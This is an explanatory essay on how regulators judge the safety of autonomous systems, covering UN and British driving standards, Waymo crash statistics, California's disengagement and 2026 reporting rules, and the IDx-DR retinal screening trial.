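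The rules set few numerical pass marks. Japan's representative told the forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The rules also leave open who counts as a competent and careful driver. The proposed guidance treats the phrase as a general concept and lets manufacturers choose how to apply it. One company might model a reference driver, with a fixed reaction time for instance, and check that its car avoids every crash this driver would avoid. Another might compare its car's behaviour with a list of things that good drivers do. The guidance doesn't presume that either approach is better, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement by comparing their cars with quite different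 drivers. Britain proposed in May that manufacturers should at least explain how they apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

Sources disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it at roughly one month after the vote, while *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, 2026, sets the timetable for Regulation No. 185. Countries have six months to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force in late January 2027. The one-month figure fits the Global Technical Regulation better, but that regulation does not by itself change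 what happens on the road. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting it.

### Britain's three candidates

Britain has argued about the choice of human for longer than most countries, and in public. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, reviewed self-driving vehicles over four years. They put forward three possible standards, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists:

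1. the car is as safe as a careful, competent person at the wheel;
2. it is as safe as somebody who never causes an accident through their own fault;
3. its overall safety is better than the average driver's.

The three standards can give different results for the same cars. In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 100 people a year, and attentive, sober drivers would have avoided 70 of those injuries. Self-driving cars then replace all the human drivers and injure 40 people a year. They easily pass the third standard because they injure fewer people than the human drivers did. If the city judges by totals, they fail the first, because attentive, sober drivers would have injured only 30. The second standard depends mostly on blame, so the cars pass if other people were to blame for all 40 injuries and fail if the software was to blame for one.

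Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The Commissions recommended that the law require a minister to publish a safety standard. When the government of the day first proposed one, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Several of those opposed wanted a more ambitious standard, but others feared that the cars couldn't meet the proposed one or that collisions wouldn't fall.

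The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. Ministers could still choose whether the vehicles' level of safety should be "equivalent" to that of such drivers or "higher".

*Automated vehicles* (2025), a submission from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), argues for holding self-driving cars to a higher safety standard than careful human drivers. Even careful drivers have momentary lapses, while a machine can watch in every direction without getting tired, so RoSPA wants the careful driver's level of safety to be the minimum. The contrast with British factories, where risks must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), strengthens this argument. A standard based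 only on comparison with a human doesn't require manufacturers to keep reducing risk, so one whose car matched a careful driver could leave off an inexpensive sensor that would have saved lives.

The Department for Transport rejected the higher standard, "better than careful driving", mainly because nobody could define it. When the Department asked for examples, many of the answers repeated behaviours people had listed for careful driving. A stricter British rule would also add to the UN requirements, which would slow authorisation and delay the expected safety benefits. One respondent worried that very cautious cars would provoke human drivers into aggressive manoeuvres.

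The point about delay is serious, but the one about definitions is weaker than it looks, because the Department admits that it found no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. A duty to make improvements at reasonable cost would raise the standard without requiring anyone to define a superhuman driver.

### From statistics to behaviours

The draft principles of June 2026 set the standard at "equivalent". Most of the ten principles describe conduct. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, respond to the emergency services and stay within the limits of its design.

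Some people had asked the Department to set a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or a record matching the safest few per cent of them, but it declined. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful crash rates in the near future. Crash rates differ between types of road, and gaps in some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. A minister also has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has a crash record on British roads.

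An examiner can judge driving behaviour in advance. Britain's driving test agency has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for self-driving cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful driver in unusually concrete terms, as someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

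The Department "considers" that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This is the weakest step in the argument, and human experience gives some reason to doubt it. Every newly qualified driver has just passed a test of behaviour, yet one in five crashes within a year, according to figures that RoSPA cites. A machine may also fail in ways that no examiner thinks to test, because examiners learned their job by watching people. The Act does require the government to report every year on how the whole fleet has performed, which provides a later statistical test.

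The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, and the next day the industry body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supported the draft as a sensible foundation. But in October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) said that operators base their safety claims on results from American cities, and that the committee was unconvinced these would carry over to London's complicated streets. The committee's opinion matters because the national government can't permit a driverless passenger service in London without the consent of the city's transport authority, so a car could meet the national standard and still be refused.

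The government does not appear to have published a final version of the principles yet. It expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to a summary of the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). According to O'Malley's *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (2026), Waymo, Wayve and Baidu are already testing robotaxis in London, and in September Wayve began to carry passengers with a safety driver on board.

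### The EU's fatality rate and Germany's balance of risks

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles include a suggested fatality rate in a footnote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk greater than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data and of how competent, careful people drive, where such data exist. Under the footnote, a manufacturer "could" consider a rate of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, given current European accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. It may use another measure if it can show that the risk is still reasonable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*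 (2026), which amended the rules in March, did not change the footnote.

One in ten million hours is also the overall limit that aviation regulators chose for accidents caused by an aircraft's systems. For a vehicle averaging 30 miles per hour, that rate equals one death in 300 million miles, about a third of the American average in 2013. For a coach averaging 60 miles per hour, it equals one death in 600 million miles, so the same hourly limit is twice as strict per mile for the faster vehicle.

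Verifying a rate of one death per 10 million hours would take, by the rule of three, 30 million hours of driving without a death. Most vehicles approved under this regulation are capped at 1,500 registrations per type each year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that the state could justify licensing automated driving only if it was expected to reduce harm compared with human driving, a standard known as a positive risk balance. This is stricter than the EU definition, which a car can satisfy by being no worse than a human. It is in one way looser than the careful-driver standard, because harms the cars prevent can offset harms they cause. The cars in the invented city injured 40 people instead of 100, so their balance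 is positive even if they caused all 40 injuries through blunders that no sober person would commit, which would count against them under the careful-driver standard.

Unlike a simple balance, the British draft directs manufacturers to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. If injuries in the city fell from 100 to 40 while injuries to cyclists rose from 10 to 15, the cars would have a positive balance but would probably still breach the British principle.

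### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the most detailed evidence on how self-driving cars compare with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers all the miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. It uses crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, and compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same kinds of road.

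Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

The serious-injury result is imprecise because it rests on only two Waymo crashes, compared with about 13 expected from the human benchmark. If the benchmark is exactly right, two crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 45% to 98%, which still rules out parity with human drivers. Waymo's later running tally, which covered 127 million miles by September 2025, showed a reduction of about 90%, so the early result was not due to chance in a small sample.

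*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, compares insurance claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with a baseline of more than 500,000 claims against human drivers.

| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Claims against Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
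| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

The advantage shrank only slightly, to 86% and 90%, when the comparison was with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

The two studies define an error differently. Kusano and colleagues counted any crash that involved a Waymo car, including those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The other study counted liability claims, which mostly arise when the insured driver is at fault. Both definitions lead to roughly the same answer, which is reassuring, but the studies are not independent. The 25.3 million miles in the claims study are part of the same driving record. Waymo also supplied data for both studies, and its employees co-wrote them. The Department for Transport cites both and warns that the findings may not hold for other operators.

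### How the benchmark changes the result

Researchers build a human benchmark by dividing the number of police-recorded crashes by an estimate of the miles people drove. Both numbers need correcting before the comparison with self-driving cars is fair.

A fair comparison first accounts for where the vehicles drive. British motorways carry about a fifth of the country's traffic but account for well under a tenth of its road deaths. Comparison with a national average therefore makes a robotaxi that stays on city streets look worse than it should, and a driverless lorry that stays on motorways look better. Kusano and colleagues left motorway-type roads out of their benchmark because Waymo's passenger service did not yet use them.

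Under-reporting of human drivers' crashes can make robotaxis look worse by comparison. America's road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report even minor scrapes. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has three property-damage crashes per million miles, and police records show two for human drivers. The fleet's crash rate looks 50% higher. But if the police record only 40% of such crashes, the true human rate is five, and the fleet's rate is 40% lower. Serious crashes give the fairest comparison because they rarely go unrecorded, but they are also the rarest.

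The choice of human driver may affect the comparison most. In a study led by John Scanlon in 2022, Waymo engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated replacing the driver who had to respond to the danger. A model of a sober driver who always watches the road avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software therefore removed three-quarters of the crashes compared with the real drivers, who had avoided none, but only a third compared with the attentive model, since it left 25% of the crashes and the model left 37.5%. The simulation was small and run by a company with a stake in the result, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, because part of the software's advantage over the average driver is that it is never drunk.

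Britain's draft principles say that any human data should come from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's crash study meets neither condition. Its benchmark includes impaired and distracted drivers, and American roads are much deadlier than British ones. RoSPA reports 1,624 road deaths in Great Britain in 2023, which over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles is about 0.49 per 100 million, less than half the American rate. A car that halved the American death rate would at best match the average British driver. The London committee's doubts have a good statistical basis, though an 85% reduction leaves some room for error.

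### How many miles parity takes

Death is the outcome that people most want to know about, and the hardest to measure. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the sum in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They asked how far a fleet must drive without killing anyone before it can claim, with 95% confidence, to be no deadlier than the average American driver. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, so the rule of three gives:

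*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that a hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The result of the comparison depends heavily on which human drivers are used as the benchmark.

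| Comparator | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, 2023 | 1.26 | 240 million |
| Average US driver, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Average British driver, 2023 | about 0.49 | about 600 million |
| EU indicative rate, at 30 mph | 0.33 | 900 million |

Fleets that are safer than the average driver can also fail the test easily. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of completing that distance without a death. Even a fleet ten times safer than average would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

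The self-driving car may not be at fault in such a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. This crash belongs in a count of fatal crashes involving Waymo, but not in a count of those Waymo caused. Either count is legitimate if the human benchmark follows the same rule. The figure of 1.09 doesn't quite follow either rule, because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

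At 127 million miles, Waymo had driven less than half the distance needed to draw a conclusion about its death rate, even with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the American injury rate at 77 per 100 million miles, so a conclusion about injuries would need only 3.9 million miles without one. Companies therefore show that their cars cause fewer injuries and ask the public to infer that they also cause fewer deaths. That inference is reasonable if self-driving cars' crashes have the same mix of severities as human drivers' crashes. It would fail for a car that almost never had minor crashes but very occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while traveling at full speed.

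### Deploying now or waiting

Kalra and Groves, also at RAND, made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled American road deaths over several decades under policies that allowed self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Waiting for the higher thresholds did not save lives in any of the long-run scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

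Part of the reason is how much Americans drive, which is about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If machines that were 10% safer than human drivers took over a tenth of that, about 350 fewer people would die each year. The other part is an assumption that self-driving cars improve faster once they are on the road and their makers can learn from experience. The Department for Transport reasons similarly when it warns that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits.

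Comparing self-driving cars with the average human driver gives an accurate estimate of the change in risk only if the cars replace average driving. A robotaxi that carries someone home from a bar may well replace a drunk driver. One that takes a passenger off a bus, or replaces a sober professional with 20 years' experience, could add risk even if it is much safer than the average driver. Software errors also spread more widely than human ones, because a faulty update reaches the entire fleet overnight, while a driver's bad habit affects only one car.

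Public reaction is the other reason for patience. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of what the company had told regulators, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. If one shocking crash can end a programme, then launching early may delay the safety benefits instead of hastening them. (Survey experiments also suggest that people want machines to be much safer than human drivers, not slightly safer.)

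A more basic problem with the early-deployment policy is that nobody could carry it out as stated. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take about 11 billion miles of driving to show that a fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, and showing a 10% improvement would take far more. No company can drive that far before it deploys. Regulators who say they will approve cars slightly better than average will in practice approve cars that look better on injuries, simulations and driving behaviour, and find out afterwards whether they cause fewer deaths.

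That makes a gradual launch more sensible than either extreme. A city can start with a few hundred cars on streets where the company has good evidence of safety, and expand as the record grows. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet of 300 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cause one death in about six years if it were only as safe as the average driver, so even a mistaken approval would do limited harm. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, similarly calls the UN rules a beginning and operational experience the true test. This policy requires a regulator willing to shrink a fleet as well as enlarge it. Britain's Act gives the government powers to penalise companies whose cars fall short, but the draft principles don't specify a crash rate at which it would use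 them.

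## Disengagement counts and why California dropped them

A small fleet of test cars has too few serious crashes to give a meaningful crash rate. For more than a decade, California instead counted how often a person had to take over from the software, which was much more common. Each takeover, or disengagement, counted as an error, and the error rate was the number of disengagements per mile driven in autonomous mode. The count was a useful proxy only if people took over about as often as the cars would otherwise have got into trouble.

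*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For a driverless car, the definition covered any deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

Every company with a testing permit had to send California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly list of its disengagements, with the place and circumstances of each. Companies did not have to report disengagements of cars they ran under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

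### An unofficial league table

Journalists and campaigners soon began ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) called the DMV figures the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. The Robot Report described Cruise's cars as the "second-best performing" in California in 2018, with one disengagement every 5,205 miles. The DMV never endorsed this use, and when it announced the last annual report in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), it said the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

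That last report covers December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, compiled these figures from it:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because even allowing for the small number of disengagements, Zoox's true figure was probably between 39,000 and 99,000 miles and Waymo's between 17,000 and 22,000. Still, it would be odd to conclude that Zoox had the safer cars. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*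 (2026), while Zoox had no deployment permit.

The count also doesn't measure harm. Human driving in the United States results in about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles. If each of Waymo's 174 disengagements had prevented an injury, its software would be about 68 times as dangerous as a human driver, which is very hard to reconcile with its driverless crash record. Nearly all the disengagements must have prevented something milder, or nothing at all, and the total doesn't show how many were of each kind.

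### Why the ratio misled

Companies decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety, as The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for the same reason. Apple, for example, reported roughly one disengagement per mile for 2018 and one every 118 miles for 2019. Its cars may have improved, but Apple had also changed its criteria in mid-2018 to count only the takeovers it considered important.

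Cautious test drivers lower a company's miles per disengagement. Suppose two companies run identical software that makes ten dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They take over 50 times and catch all ten mistakes. The second tells its drivers to take over only when they are sure they need to. They take over 12 times, catch nine of the mistakes and have one crash. The first company scores 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second more than 8,000, so the second looks about four times better despite its crash.

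Publishing disengagement counts gave companies a reason to have their safety drivers take over less often. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company did this, because there is no record of the takeovers that didn't happen. Still, a regulator shouldn't reward a safety driver for hesitating to take over.

Driving on easy roads also improves the score. A car that needs help every 50,000 miles on motorways and every 5,000 miles downtown would average about 26,000 miles per disengagement if it did 90% of its driving on motorways, and about 5,500 if it did 90% downtown. Waymo made a version of this point about its 2018 results, saying that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing" because each one exposed a problem that engineers could fix. Waymo had an interest in explaining its disengagements this way, but the argument is correct.

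The exemption for deployed cars made this problem worse. Once a company's cars drove well enough in a district to sell rides there, those miles no longer counted toward its score, while the harder miles still did. By September 2025, driverless taxis were carrying passengers for nearly five million miles a month in California, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. At that pace, they drove about as far in two months as all the test fleets had in a year. Consumer Watchdog had already argued in 2018 that companies should keep disclosing disengagement data after deployment, as Automotive Testing Technology International reported.

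### What the counts were good for

The figures were more useful for tracking one company over time, provided it kept its definition of a disengagement and its kind of driving roughly constant. Zoox averaged about 1,700 miles between disengagements in 2019 and 1,627 in 2020, according to Claims Journal and The Robot Report. By the last report, its figure was more than 35 times higher. A looser definition could explain some of the increase, as Apple's figures show, but Zoox probably did improve a lot.

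Even a single company's trend can be misleading. Waymo's average rose from 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017 to 11,000 in 2018, then didn't quite double over the next seven years, while the company built a large commercial service with no drivers. Most of that progress took place in cars whose disengagements Waymo didn't have to report.

Disengagements were also useful because they were frequent. Waymo averaged between 14 and 15 a month, so a doubling after a bad software update would probably have stood out within a month or two, whereas a doubling of fatal crashes could go unnoticed for years. California lost most of this advantage by collecting the reports annually, so a disengagement in December 2024 did not become public until February 2026.

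A very low score may still be informative. Consumer Watchdog cited Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement, down from the year before, as a bad sign for the robotaxi Nuro was developing with Uber and Lucid. Nuro's drivers may have been unusually careful or its routes unusually hard, but a company whose drivers step in that often should explain why before it removes them.

### What companies report now

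On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that abolished disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies had lobbied for the change, partly to avoid the work of reporting harmless events. The replacement has five main parts, and a company's duties depend on its permit. The table is based on the DMV's rules for *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

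| What companies report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if the car needs a person ready to take over |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, if the car needs no driver |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Crashes | On federal deadlines | On federal deadlines | On federal deadlines |
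| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

A system failure is a malfunction that stops the software from reliably doing its share of the driving. The company reports it if a person took over in response, even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. This excludes precautionary takeovers from the count, but the company still has to judge which takeovers were precautionary. If a car with no faulty parts misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver grabs the wheel, the company could call that either a software failure or a precaution by the driver.

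An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or was on railway tracks. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV previously learned of such incidents from the news and social media.

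Even so, the definition misses some long stops. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The State Assembly's paper also says that the cars eventually completed their trips. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself does not count as an immobilization, so the official count for a similar night could be much lower than 1,593.

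Hard braking has the most exact trigger. A company must report any braking by the software that

- cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph),
- at a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity,
- for 0.5 seconds or longer,
- on public roads where the limit is 35 mph or higher.

A car that slowed from 35 to 28 mph in a little under 0.6 seconds would qualify. The DMV has reason to track braking because 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to it from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, according to a study that the State Assembly cites. An instrument can measure braking, which fixes the worst defect of the old count, its reliance on someone deciding what "safety" required.

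Counting hard braking doesn't fix the incentive, though, because a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing and still adds to its maker's total. The DMV can partly correct for this because companies must report what the software identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object". The speed limit also excludes most streets in San Francisco, where robotaxis do much of their driving, from the count.

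Companies now send the DMV crash reports in the federal format, whatever permit they hold, and would still have to if the federal government dropped its own requirement. The mileage reports let the DMV turn all these counts into rates, which it previously couldn't do for deployed cars from its own reports. Testing companies had 120 days after the rules took effect before most of the new reporting began, so nobody has a full year of data yet.

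### Miles first, then a safety case

The new rules also require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it can deploy driverless cars. Lorries and other vehicles over 10,000 pounds need 500,000 miles at each stage, of which up to 400,000 can be outside California. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph or less need 10,000. Some later changes, such as moving into a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph, require a further 25,000 miles for an ordinary car.

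These are minimum amounts of exposure, with no maximum number of errors. Nuro's test mileage for the last reporting year would cover the first 50,000 miles three times, even though a human took over every 646 miles on average. By the rule of three, even 100,000 miles without an injury would show only that injuries are rarer than about one in 33,000 miles. Showing that they are as rare as the American average would take 3.9 million injury-free miles.

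The DMV therefore relies mainly on the company's safety case, which must cover 14 subjects, including the conditions in which the car can operate, how the company tests it, how remote staff support it and what happens after a crash. The company describes its evidence rather than submitting all of it, and can choose which engineering standards to follow as long as it states them. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review the safety case.

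Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules never define this phrase. The UN rules use similar words but add a comparison with a competent human driver, while California's rules include neither that comparison nor a numerical limit.

### Penalties and the suspension of Cruise

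Until 2026, the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a company's permit. It can now also cut the size of a fleet, restrict where, when or in what weather the cars run, or require a person on board. A company can have the restriction lifted by submitting data that show it has fixed the problem. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It can also suspend a deployment permit at once if the company has misrepresented safety information.

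Since July 1, police officers have been able to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars. The company must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, but a notice carries no fine or other fixed penalty.

The new restrictions resemble an arrangement that the DMV had to improvise for Cruise in 2023. That August, days after a state commission allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to close the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. It left the company's permits in force, which showed that it would tolerate a good deal of disruption.

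The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet in a crash on October 2. According to the State Assembly's paper, officials also accused Cruise of pausing the video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video. It never got the permits back.

The DMV did not base this decision on a rate. It had not told Cruise how many injuries per million miles it would accept, and one crash would have been poor evidence that the company had exceeded such a limit. The limit was implicit, and outsiders can't tell whether the crash or the dispute over the video mattered more, because the two came together.

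Both grounds are sensible reasons to suspend a permit, even without statistics. Every Cruise robotaxi ran the same software and might have made the same manoeuvre the next day. The accusation about the video was at least as damaging, because the DMV depended on companies to report their own failures. If Cruise's account of one crash was unreliable, the DMV couldn't trust the rest of the company's data.

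The DMV's treatment of Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, suggests that a crash need not be severe for the agency to withdraw a company's permission to test without a driver. In October 2021, one of Pony.ai's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a rounding error made the software shut itself off. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permission for driverless testing. Federal investigators later accepted Pony.ai's repair, and the company was testing again by late 2022, with a safety driver on board.

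These are the only two companies that the State Assembly's paper lists as having faced DMV action, and each lost permission after a single crash. (The Robot Report mentions a third, Pegasus Technology Holdings, whose permit the DMV moved to suspend because the company had not filed a disengagement report.) Under the 2026 rules, the DMV could have ordered the August cut to Cruise's fleet instead of negotiating it. But there would still have been no published limit on how many fire engines Cruise's cars could block before the DMV halved its fleet.

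## How medical device regulators judge an autonomous diagnosis

Unlike California's DMV, companies that test medical devices in formal trials write down which result will count as success before they recruit the first patient, so they can't pick a limit that makes the device look good after seeing the data.

The best-documented example is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. Staff at a family doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist, clears them until the next screening, or rejects the pictures as too poor to judge.

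### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how IDx tested its device on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye. An outside company locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx away from it until the end.

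The reference standard, which set the correct answers for marking the software, was much more demanding. Certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of each retina, and used scans to measure its thickness. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers. A patient counted as diseased if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or a swollen central retina.

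The software and the readers both gave results for 819 people. The readers found disease in 198 of them, and the software flagged 173 of those. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, was 87.2% under the statistical model that IDx had specified in advance (87.4% by simple division). The software cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, was 90.7% after correcting for the extra patients with high blood sugar whom IDx had recruited partway through to find enough cases.

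### What "exceeded" meant

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The specificity claim is well supported, since its 95% confidence interval (88.3% to 92.7%) is entirely above 82.5%. But the interval for sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could easily be below 85%.

According to the paper's methods section, IDx had to reject the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The better-known figures of 85% and 82.5% were the "alternative" hypotheses, which statisticians use to decide how many patients a trial needs. If the device really caught 85% of cases, a trial with 149 diseased participants would have an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity below 75%.

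The best estimate of sensitivity exceeded 85%, but at the usual confidence level the trial showed only that sensitivity exceeded 75%. Catching about 161 of the 198 cases, or 81%, would have been enough to show that. To show that a device with a true sensitivity of 87.2% exceeds 85%, IDx would have needed roughly 2,300 diseased participants, more than 11 times as many as it had.

Abràmoff and colleagues also treated 75% as the real floor in their worst-case analysis. Forty participants had no grade from the expert readers. Assuming that the software was wrong about all of them, the researchers put sensitivity at 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, and noted that this would still pass. The software also rejected the pictures of 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to 83%. Leaving them out is fair as long as clinics retest or refer such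 patients, as the device's instructions direct.

### Where the thresholds came from

According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the thresholds reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, and IDx had discussed them with the FDA. The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes on its page *IDx-DR*, gives the same reason in nearly the same words. Neither document derives the thresholds from the harm a missed case causes.

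It is odd to base a safety limit on expected enrolment, but understandable in this case. Raising the floor from 75% to 80% would have required about 530 diseased participants instead of 149, and at the trial's rate of disease, IDx would have had to test more than 2,000 people to find them. The limit was a negotiated compromise between the certainty the regulator wanted and the number of patients the company could recruit.

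IDx and the FDA didn't justify the 75% floor by comparing it with the performance of human doctors, and the trial had no arm in which ordinary eye doctors examined the same patients. IDx could have made the comparison using earlier research. In three studies that used the same severity scale, ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, so the floor was just above the best of those results. Regulators of self-driving cars would be familiar with this kind of argument.

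### The errors in a thousand patients

Abràmoff and colleagues give the prevalence of disease in the trial as 23.8%, though 198 out of 819 is 24.2%. At 23.8%, a clinic that tests 1,000 patients will see 238 with the disease and 762 without. The software misses 12.8% of those with the disease, about 30 people, and wrongly refers 9.3% of those without it, about 71. The 30 missed cases are 12.8% of patients with the disease, 3% of all patients tested, and about 4% of patients the software doesn't refer.

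| Exposure | Number of people | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 238 | 13% |
| Everyone tested | 1,000 | 3% |
| People the software cleared | 721 | 4% |

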